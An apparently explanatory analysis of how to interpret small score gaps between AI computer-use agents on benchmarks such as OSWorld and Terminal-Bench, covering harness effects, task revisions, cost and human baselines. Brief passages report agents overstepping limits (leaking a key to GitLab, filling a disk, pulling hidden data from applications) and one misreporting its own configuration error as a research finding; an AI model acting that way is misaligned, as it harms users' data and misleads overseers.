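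Anthropic recommends treating leads below 3 points with skepticism until the setups are documented and matched. Scores differed by just under 2 points across the moderate range of resource settings, and ordinary chance adds another 1 or 2. The 3-point threshold is a rule of thumb based mainly on one benchmark with 89 tasks. Larger leads can also come from the setup, since scores differed by 6 points across the full range of settings.

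Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment on a desktop benchmark, and the 6-point difference may not carry over. OSWorld's tasks rarely need as much memory as a large software build, and the benchmark mainly limits steps rather than time. A slow virtual machine could still hurt an agent if a screenshot is taken before a menu has opened. The closest desktop evidence comes from differences between harnesses. Changes to the harness were worth 4.8 and 5.8 points in Anthropic's own rerun, and Claude Opus 4.5's scores on two harnesses differed by about 10 points, as the first section described. Measuring the effect of hardware directly would require running the same agent on OSWorld several times with different amounts of memory and different delays before each screenshot.

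### Eight points in twelve days

Terminal-Bench sets a time limit for each task, so a slow model or harness also lowers an agent's score. On May 28, 2026, Anthropic reported 74.6% for Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the Terminus-2 harness. On June 9, it reported 82.7% for the same model at the same effort with the mini-SWE-agent harness. Each figure is an average of five attempts at 89 tasks.

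Anthropic explained that the way Terminus-2 waits for commands makes attempts time out more often. At a higher effort setting, Terminus-2 had 2.7 times as many timeouts as mini-SWE-agent. The two tests also ran on different cloud services, so the harness may not account for the whole 8.1-point difference.

The change altered the comparison with GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's May table, GPT-5.5 had 78.2% and led Opus 4.8 by 3.6 points. By June, there were three newer figures for GPT-5.5:

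| Harness | Who ran it | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8's lead, at 82.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard | 81% | +1.7 points |
| mini-SWE-agent | Anthropic | 83% | −0.3 |
| Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent | Not stated | 83.4% | −0.7 |

The second row is the closest match because both models used the same harness on the same kind of cluster, although GPT-5.5 ran at a higher effort setting. Their scores in that row are practically the same. Anyone who concluded in May that GPT-5.5 was clearly better at terminal work would have been relying largely on the effect of Terminus-2's timeouts.

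Repairing tasks and extending time limits can also widen the gap between two models. In Anthropic's April tests, Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the standard limits and 92.1% with repaired tasks and a four-hour limit. GPT-5.4, in the Codex harness, went from 68.3% to 75.3%, so Mythos Preview's lead grew from 13.7 points to 16.8. The separate effects of the repairs and the extra time are unknown because both changes were made together.

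### Scores from different dates

OSWorld's instructions and checkers have changed several times while developers were reporting scores on it. Old scores usually stay on the leaderboard after a change, even though nobody has retested those agents on the revised tasks.

Suppose a model scores 80.0% in January, and six of its failures are correct solutions that faulty checkers rejected. If the developers repair those checkers in March, the same model would score 81.7%. A new model that scores 81.7% in April then appears to be 1.7 points better, but it may be no better. Repairs that make checkers accept more correct solutions favor models tested later.

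Rewritten instructions are harder to adjust for because they affect agents differently. In the experiment described earlier, clearer wording helped GPT-5 far more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so applying the same correction to every agent's old score would not make the old scores comparable with new ones.

About a tenth of OSWorld's tasks depend on live websites, which change in ways the benchmark's developers did not choose. If these changes break four tasks that an agent would otherwise pass, its score falls by 1.1 points.

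Anthropic estimated the size of this kind of drift for Toolathlon, a test of office work through software tools. When it froze the financial data and software that the tasks depend on, scores were about 3 points higher than with the original setup. The difference was about the same for all the Claude models it tested, so it cancels out when two Claude models are compared, but not when a Claude model is compared with a model on the public leaderboard.

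A new version of a benchmark can make a model look much worse. Opus 4.7 scored 63.4% on version 1.1 of Finance Agent, a test of research into company filings, and 51.5% on the harder version 2. Opus 4.8 scored 53.9% on version 2. A reader who overlooked the version numbers would think the newer model was 9.5 points worse, when it scored 2.4 points higher on version 2.

The hosted model may also have changed. In April, Anthropic left out a Terminal-Bench result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro under the longer time limit because it could no longer reproduce earlier scores, including its own from February. Anthropic did not identify the cause.

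The most reliable remedy is to retest an older agent whenever the benchmark or the setup changes, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7. The rerun shows how much of a later gain comes from the change in testing rather than a better agent.

### Who ran the test?

Many published scores come from the company that developed the model. The company has an interest in a high score and can try many settings before publishing a score. It also knows the model best and may be the only one able to test it before release. Benchmark maintainers have less at stake and can run all the models the same way.

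In the few cases where a model has both a developer's score and an official or public leaderboard score from similar setups, the two are close. On OSWorld-Verified, Anthropic reports 85.0% for Fable 5, and the official results list 86.0%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic measured 29.0% for Opus 5, and the public leaderboard lists 30.0%. These comparisons could still miss a setup effect of several points, because the standard error is 3.5 to 5 points per model.

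The figures diverge much more when the setups differ. OfficeQA Pro contains 133 questions about old US Treasury documents. Anthropic gave models the text of the relevant documents in its test, while Databricks, which created the benchmark, gave them images of the pages.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Newer model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with extracted text | 66.2% | 67.1% (Mythos 5) | 0.9 points |
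| Databricks, with page images | 48.1% | 57.9% (Fable 5) | 9.8 points |

The newer model appears under two names because Anthropic and Databricks tested different configurations of it, but both have the same weights. The two results can both be right, since only one test involves reading a scanned table, which seems to be where the newer model has improved most.

Opus 4.7 scores 52.8% on the public Toolathlon leaderboard, 3.7 points behind Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic reports 59.3%, which would put Opus 2.8 points ahead. About 3 of the 6.5 points between the two Opus scores come from the frozen data. The leaderboard also used the default settings, while Anthropic used maximum effort.

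An independent score is not necessarily a better measure of what a model can do, since the test setup may not suit the model. It is more useful for comparing models, provided that the maintainers treated them alike. Verification also takes time, so readers who want to compare the newest models often have only the developers' figures. On September 3, Yutori noted that the official OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard had last changed on June 25. Yutori's own page adds results from other sources and includes the company's model, Navigator n2, which was 1.2 points behind GPT-5.5 with 150 steps.

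### What a report must disclose

Readers can judge whether two scores are comparable only if both reports describe their test setups. The table lists what a computer-use report needs to include and what Anthropic disclosed about its OSWorld-Verified test of Opus 4.8.

| What to disclose | Anthropic's test of Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Benchmark, version and number of tasks | OSWorld-Verified, 361 tasks, with no date for the task files |
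| What the agent sees | A screen at 1080p resolution |
| Actions and tools | Mouse, keyboard, a zoom tool and batched actions |
| Limits | 100 steps per task and 128,000 tokens per turn |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum, with a chart of the lower levels |
| Attempts and runs | One attempt per task, averaged over five runs |
| Hardware and delays | An Ubuntu virtual machine, with no memory size or waiting time |
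| Treatment of crashes and failed setups | Not described |
| Source of rivals' scores | Their developers' reports or public leaderboards |

Headline scores usually come with less detail than this, and the detail was enough to reveal the change in the token limit. But another team could not reproduce the test exactly, because it would have to guess which version of the tasks Anthropic used, how long the harness waited before taking a screenshot, and whether an attempt counted as a failure if the virtual machine crashed.

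Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed hardware allocation and a hard limit for each task. The two should be far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes, but close enough that scores at the two settings differ by no more than chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the recommended amount met this standard. Anthropic also suggests running tests at different times and on different days to average out changes in server speed.

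Publishing the trajectories would be even better, because outsiders could then see whether an agent failed through its own mistakes or because it ran out of steps, tokens or memory. Someone might have found the zoom bug earlier if other people could have read the failed attempts.

### Each developer's best setup, or one for everyone?

Developers have a good argument for using their own harnesses. Customers don't use a model by itself, and companies often train their models to work with particular tools. A model that has learned to zoom in on small text will do worse in a harness without a zoom tool, but that lower score is a poor guide to how it will perform in a product that has one. The choice of a shared harness also affects scores. Opus 4.8 scored 8.1 points lower in Terminus-2, which was a common setup, than in mini-SWE-agent.

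The argument for a common setup is that it removes explanations for a score difference other than the model. If each developer uses its own harness, a three-point lead could come from a better model, more steps, a better zoom tool or more time spent adjusting the prompt. Developers with more money can also try more configurations and publish the best result. A common setup limits this, and any fault in it at least affects every developer, though not always equally.

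The right test setup depends on the claim. A company that wants to buy a finished agent should compare complete products, each in its best configuration and at a known cost. A developer that says its new model is three points better than another at computer use should run both models in at least one common harness with the same limits, because the claim is about the model.

Running both models in two harnesses is better still. If the same model leads by a similar margin in both, the setup probably doesn't explain the lead. If the order changes, as it did for the two Mythos models on ScreenSpot-Pro, the developer should publish all four scores and say which model works better with which tools.

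## What does a real gap say about capability?

Suppose an evaluator ran Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 many times in several harnesses, repaired the faulty checkers, and still found that Fable 5 led by 2.6 points on OSWorld-Verified. The lead would be real, and Fable 5 would reliably finish about nine more of the benchmark's 361 tasks. But those tasks are short desktop jobs, and someone who wants an agent to file expense claims needs to know whether the lead carries over to longer work.

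### The same model at 83% and 21%

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified and completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Both benchmarks come from XLANG Lab and use an Ubuntu desktop, so the difference is mainly in the tasks. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents take about 30 actions per task in the older benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 in the new one. The new tasks also involve more software, averaging 2.44 applications or services each, compared with 1.35.

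Completion falls as the tasks get longer.

| Time a skilled person needs | Share of tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 20% to 24% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 10% or less for every model shown |
| Over 163 minutes | 0% for every model shown |

Success rates clearly fall as tasks get longer, but a rate of zero on the longest tasks doesn't prove that these agents could never finish one. With only 108 tasks, each of these groups is small, and the times are annotators' estimates.

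Task length explains only part of the drop from 83%. Opus 4.7 scored 82.8% on OSWorld-Verified, where tasks take people about two minutes, but no more than 24% on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. Agents were weakest on tasks that depend on unstated information, have many items to track, contain conflicting sources or change partway through. OSWorld's short tasks seldom have these features, so a three-point gain on those tasks is weak evidence that an agent handles these features better.

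### Results since June

In September 2026, Anthropic published new OSWorld 2.0 results in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.1% | 72.9% |

Each figure is an average of five runs at maximum reasoning effort, with a limit of 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the checkpoints that needed a judge. Anthropic used the August release of the tasks with later fixes. The best completion rate has roughly doubled since June, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the tasks changed.

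Fable 5 leads Opus 5 by 2.6 points on the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified but trails it by 3.5 points, or nearly four tasks per run, on the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Fable 5's safeguards may explain some of this reversal, because Anthropic gave it a zero on any OSWorld 2.0 task where the safeguards intervened. Four blocked tasks that it would otherwise have completed would be enough to account for the 3.5-point gap. A customer who needs those tasks done would count them as failures, but they aren't evidence that the underlying model is worse at using a computer.

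Most figures from other developers are partial scores. Yutori listed these on September 3, all with a limit of 500 steps.

| Model | Developer | Partial score | Reasoning effort | Batched actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | Maximum | Not listed |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | Maximum | Not listed |
| Navigator n2 | Yutori | 65.2% | Medium | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 62.7% | Maximum | Yes |
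| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 59.0% | Not listed | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 58.3% | Maximum | Not listed |

The same list has Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, 5.3 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. But it also has older scores of 70.6% for Opus 5 and 66.1% for Fable 5. When Anthropic retested these two models on the August tasks, they scored 4.8 and 6.8 points higher. If OpenAI used an earlier release of the tasks, the change could explain most or all of Fable 5.1's lead. All these results predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

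### Two metrics and two winners

In the June tests, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5%, slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 with batched actions at 48.9%. But GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 18.2%, a difference of between five and six tasks. A developer could therefore rank either model first by choosing which of the two scores to report.

GPT-5.5 made some progress on more tasks than Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.7 got further on the tasks where it made any. In the runs whose behavior Yuan and colleagues analyzed, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%. Both averaged about 49% over all tasks, so GPT-5.5 must have averaged about 61% on the tasks where it scored above zero (49/0.81), and Opus 4.7 about 71% (49/0.69).

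An employee who plans to review and complete every form might therefore prefer GPT-5.5, which leaves fewer blank, even though Opus 4.7 finishes more.

The two models also have different strengths. On the 45 tasks that need visual and spatial precision, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 51.2%, compared with 43.9% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 did better on tasks where the agent has to ask the user for something, scoring 52.0% to GPT-5.5's 43.1%, but there are only six such tasks.

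The two kinds of score can differ even more in professional work. Legal Agent Benchmark has agents produce legal documents and grades each one against a list of expert-written criteria. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of the criteria but met all of them on only 19.09% of the tasks. A law firm could find the drafts very useful but still have to correct about four in five before sending them to a client.

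Rankings by preference can disagree with rankings by requirements, too. AA-Briefcase tests long office projects and uses a panel of AI models to compare the results. It expresses these comparisons as Elo ratings, a scale on which a lead of *d* points usually means a win probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports ratings of 1,800 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1,785 for Fable 5.2, although Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often. On the usual scale, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons. In September, Fable 5.1 also met more of the requirements than Opus 5 (61.5% against 57.2%) but had a lower rating for presentation.

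### What a completed task costs

Agents' fees per task differ far more than their scores. The table divides the June cost per attempt by the completion rate. The last column adds an invented $20 for a person to check each attempt.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task | With a $20 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | $72.40 | $351 | $449 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | $33.60 | $185 | $295 |
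| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | $25.50 | $196 | $350 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | $2.40 | $52 | $487 |

MiniMax M3's low price is less of a bargain if someone has to search through about 22 attempts to find one that worked. Opus 4.8 scores 2.4 points higher than Opus 4.7 but costs $38.80 more per attempt, or about $1,600 for each additional task completed. A buyer could reasonably choose Opus 4.7 even while accepting that Opus 4.8 is better.

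A model with cheaper tokens can cost more to use. Opus 5.5 charges half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but Franzen reports that on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 it cost an average of $12.82 per task at maximum effort, compared with $6.72 for Fable 5.2 at high effort. Their scores at those settings were nearly identical. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting below.

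### Damage that the score leaves out

Another harmful side effect in OSWorld 2.0, besides the key that Claude Sonnet 4.6 published on GitLab, occurred in an audio-mixing task. An agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of free disk space but downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway, using up the remaining space. A full disk can crash other programs or prevent a user from saving open work.

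In about 14% of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 trajectories, the agent extracted hidden information from an application instead of finding it through the interface. This can be harmless on a test machine, but on an office computer it could expose information the user never meant the agent to read.

These effects matter more when the gap is small. Fable 5.1's completion rate is 2.1 points higher than Opus 5's, or about two tasks per run. If Fable 5.1 had leaked a password or destroyed a file in three more of its successful tasks than Opus 5 had, a user who counts those tasks as failures would rank Opus 5 first.

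### Which humans does an agent beat?

Fable 5's 86.0% is above the "human level" of 72.36% on OSWorld. Xie and colleagues got the human figure from computer science students who had basic computer skills but hadn't seen the tasks or used the software before. The students passed the checkers on 267 of the original 369 tasks.

The students' 28% failure rate doesn't mean that office workers get 28% of their routine computer tasks wrong. An accountant who uses spreadsheets every day would probably do better than a student opening LibreOffice Calc for the first time. Some of the students' 102 failures could also be due to vague instructions or faulty checkers.

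The students also took the test before the July 2025 revision. If, hypothetically, the revision repaired 36 of the tasks they failed, and they passed all 36 on a retest, their score would rise to 82.1%. Fable 5's lead over them would shrink from 13.6 points to 3.9. The comparison therefore depends heavily on testing people and agents on the same tasks.

The score supports the claim that Fable 5 finishes more of these short tasks than students who were new to the software. To show that an agent is better than a practiced worker, evaluators would have to give both the same revised tasks, with the same time to look things up and check the result.

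OSWorld 2.0 has no comparable human success rate. Its quality control showed that skilled people can do the tasks, but calling their score 100% would be misleading because the developers revised or removed the tasks that caused trouble. Opus 4.8 was "above human level" on OSWorld in the same month that it failed about four fifths of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which are longer.

### The best case for a small gap

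Near the top of a scale, a small gain in successes can be a large reduction in failures. Fable 5 fails 14.0% of OSWorld-Verified's tasks and Opus 5 fails 16.6%, so Fable 5 has 16% fewer failures. If 5% of the tasks are impossible to pass honestly, the avoidable failures are 9.0% and 11.6% of tasks, and Fable 5 has 22% fewer of them.

The value of this gap depends on how serious a failure is. On 1,000 similar tasks, Fable 5 would fail 26 fewer times. If a person can redo each failed task in two minutes, that saves less than an hour, while checking all 1,000 results at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours with either agent. But if a failure means sending a payment to the wrong account, avoiding 26 failures could easily justify a higher price.

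A more ambitious argument is that small differences compound over the steps of a long task, as they do over its checkpoints. If an agent must get all *n* steps right, and gets each one right with probability *q*, it succeeds with probability *qⁿ*. Over 50 steps, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step succeeds 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), while one that is 98% reliable succeeds 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

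However, a one-point gap on a benchmark is much smaller than a one-point gap per step, because the benchmark score already covers many steps. If an OSWorld task takes 30 steps, success rates of 86.0% and 83.4% correspond to reliabilities of about 99.50% and 99.40% per step, a difference of only a tenth of a point. Over 318 steps, the formula predicts success rates of about 20% for Fable 5 and 15% for Opus 5.

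The actual OSWorld 2.0 results contradict this prediction. Fable 5 completed 36.1% of the tasks and Opus 5 completed 39.6%, so both did much better than predicted, and in the opposite order. The calculation is rough, since the number of steps varies by agent and Fable 5's safeguards prevented it from completing some tasks. But the mismatch shows the danger of extrapolating from a short test when a longer one is available.

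The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but the Legal Agent Benchmark results show that they can be far from independent. Every task has at least 23 criteria. If Fable 5.1 had met each criterion independently with a probability of 90.81%, it would have fully passed at most about 11% of the tasks (0.9081²³). For a task with the median of 56 criteria, the chance of a full pass would be about 0.5%. Fable 5.1 actually passed 19.09% of the tasks, because its errors were concentrated in some of them. When errors cluster like this, fixing one often doesn't raise the completion rate, because the task still fails for another reason.

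Agents can also recover from mistakes. An agent that gets 2% of its steps wrong but repairs half of those errors does as well over 50 steps as an agent that gets 1% wrong and repairs none. In OSWorld 2.0, agents spent less than 7% of their activity on recovery and repair, which Yuan and colleagues see as a clear opportunity for improvement. The low share suggests that many errors went uncorrected, but it doesn't show how many, since undoing a bad edit may take only one keystroke.

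Long tasks demand much more reliability than short ones, as the compounding argument holds, and the completion rates by task length support this. But we can't use the argument to predict performance on office work from a 2.6-point lead on OSWorld unless we know which errors the better agent avoids and whether the other agent would have caught them.

### When several benchmarks agree

A small lead is more convincing if it appears on several benchmarks. Suppose an agent is two points ahead on each of *k* benchmarks, and each gap has a standard error of *s*. If the errors in any two of the gaps have a correlation of ρ, then the standard error of the average gap is

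SE = *s* × √((1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*).

Suppose one agent leads another by two points on each of five benchmarks, and each lead has a standard error of two points. If the errors are uncorrelated, the average lead has a standard error of 0.9 points, so it is 2.2 standard errors above zero, although each individual lead is only one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average rises to 1.5 points, and the average lead is only 1.3 standard errors above zero.

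Errors are likely to be correlated if the benchmarks share a harness, since a broken zoom tool would affect all of them, or if the tasks are similar or the same AI model grades them. Five desktop tests in one company's harness therefore provide less evidence than five tests with different tasks, graders and evaluators. The evidence is also weaker if whoever chose the benchmarks had already seen the results, since someone picking five out of twenty can often find five that favor the same model.

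Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 on many tests. The table lists six that involve computer or office work.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks completed | 41.7% | 39.6% |
| OfficeQA Pro, questions on Treasury documents | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Chartography, reading charts with tools | 86.2% | 83.0% |
| GDP.pdf, reading professional documents with tools | 85.1% | 85.5% |
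| GDPval-AA v2, professional tasks | 1,853 Elo | 1,824 Elo |
| AA-Briefcase, long office projects | 1,694 Elo | 1,685 Elo |

Fable 5.1 leads on five of the six tests. The research company Artificial Analysis ran the last two itself, so a fault in Anthropic's harness can't explain all the results. The overall pattern is better evidence of a small general advantage than the 2.1-point gap on OSWorld 2.0 alone. It isn't conclusive, because two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 22% of the time if the tests were independent.

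An average can also hide a difference that matters. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A software company choosing by the overall index alone would pick the model that scores lower on software engineering.

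### What users prefer

Benchmarks are substitutes for the judgment of people who want work done, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, asked such people directly. A user sets up a virtual computer and writes a task. Two unnamed agents then attempt it on identical machines, and the user watches both recordings, chooses the better agent and says whether each one did the task correctly. After filtering, the study had 2,201 votes on 12 agents. The top five were:

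| Agent | Elo rating | Attempts judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,167 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,140 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1,092 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1,064 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1,043 | 41.8% |

Correctness was the main influence on users' choices, but users also valued agents that corrected their own mistakes and asked sensible questions. UI-TARS-1.5's correctness rate was 12.5 points higher than that of OpenAI's Operator, yet its rating implies that users would prefer it only about 54% of the time. CoAct-1 ranked below Operator despite being correct more often, but it had only 110 votes, so its advantage in correctness could be chance.

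Several leading agents ranked in a different order than on OSWorld. Wang and colleagues also sorted 1,000 of the users' tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, and the rankings differed between the two groups. UI-TARS-1.5 did relatively better on the OSWorld-like tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks overestimate agents that have become too specialized. Another possible reason is that some agents are better at those kinds of tasks. Either way, the benchmark ranking is a poor guide to which agent people will prefer for other work.

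User judgments have weaknesses too. Most participants were paid, and someone watching a recording can miss a wrong value in a spreadsheet that a checker would catch. The agents are also old, so the table is not evidence about today's leading agents. It does show that a real difference in success rate can have a surprisingly small effect on what users choose.

### Trying the models on a company's own work

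Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that in the October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements the organization would apply to an employee. They consider this a failure because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

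The failures often came from poor judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart with too much information. These mistakes are hard to predict from a desktop benchmark, where the goal is usually clear and a checker can look up the result.

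In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra met an average of 65% of the requirements in the November round, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, although the two leading models roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. A near tie on many benchmarks therefore didn't mean that the models were interchangeable for this organization. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, and even Fable 5.2's large lead wasn't enough for the organization to hand over the work.

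The 17-point gap comes from one organization's tasks and standards, so it may not hold elsewhere. A different model leads on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. A company that wants to automate its own work would learn more from giving both models a sample of its real tasks and counting the results it could use without corrections than from either overall ranking.
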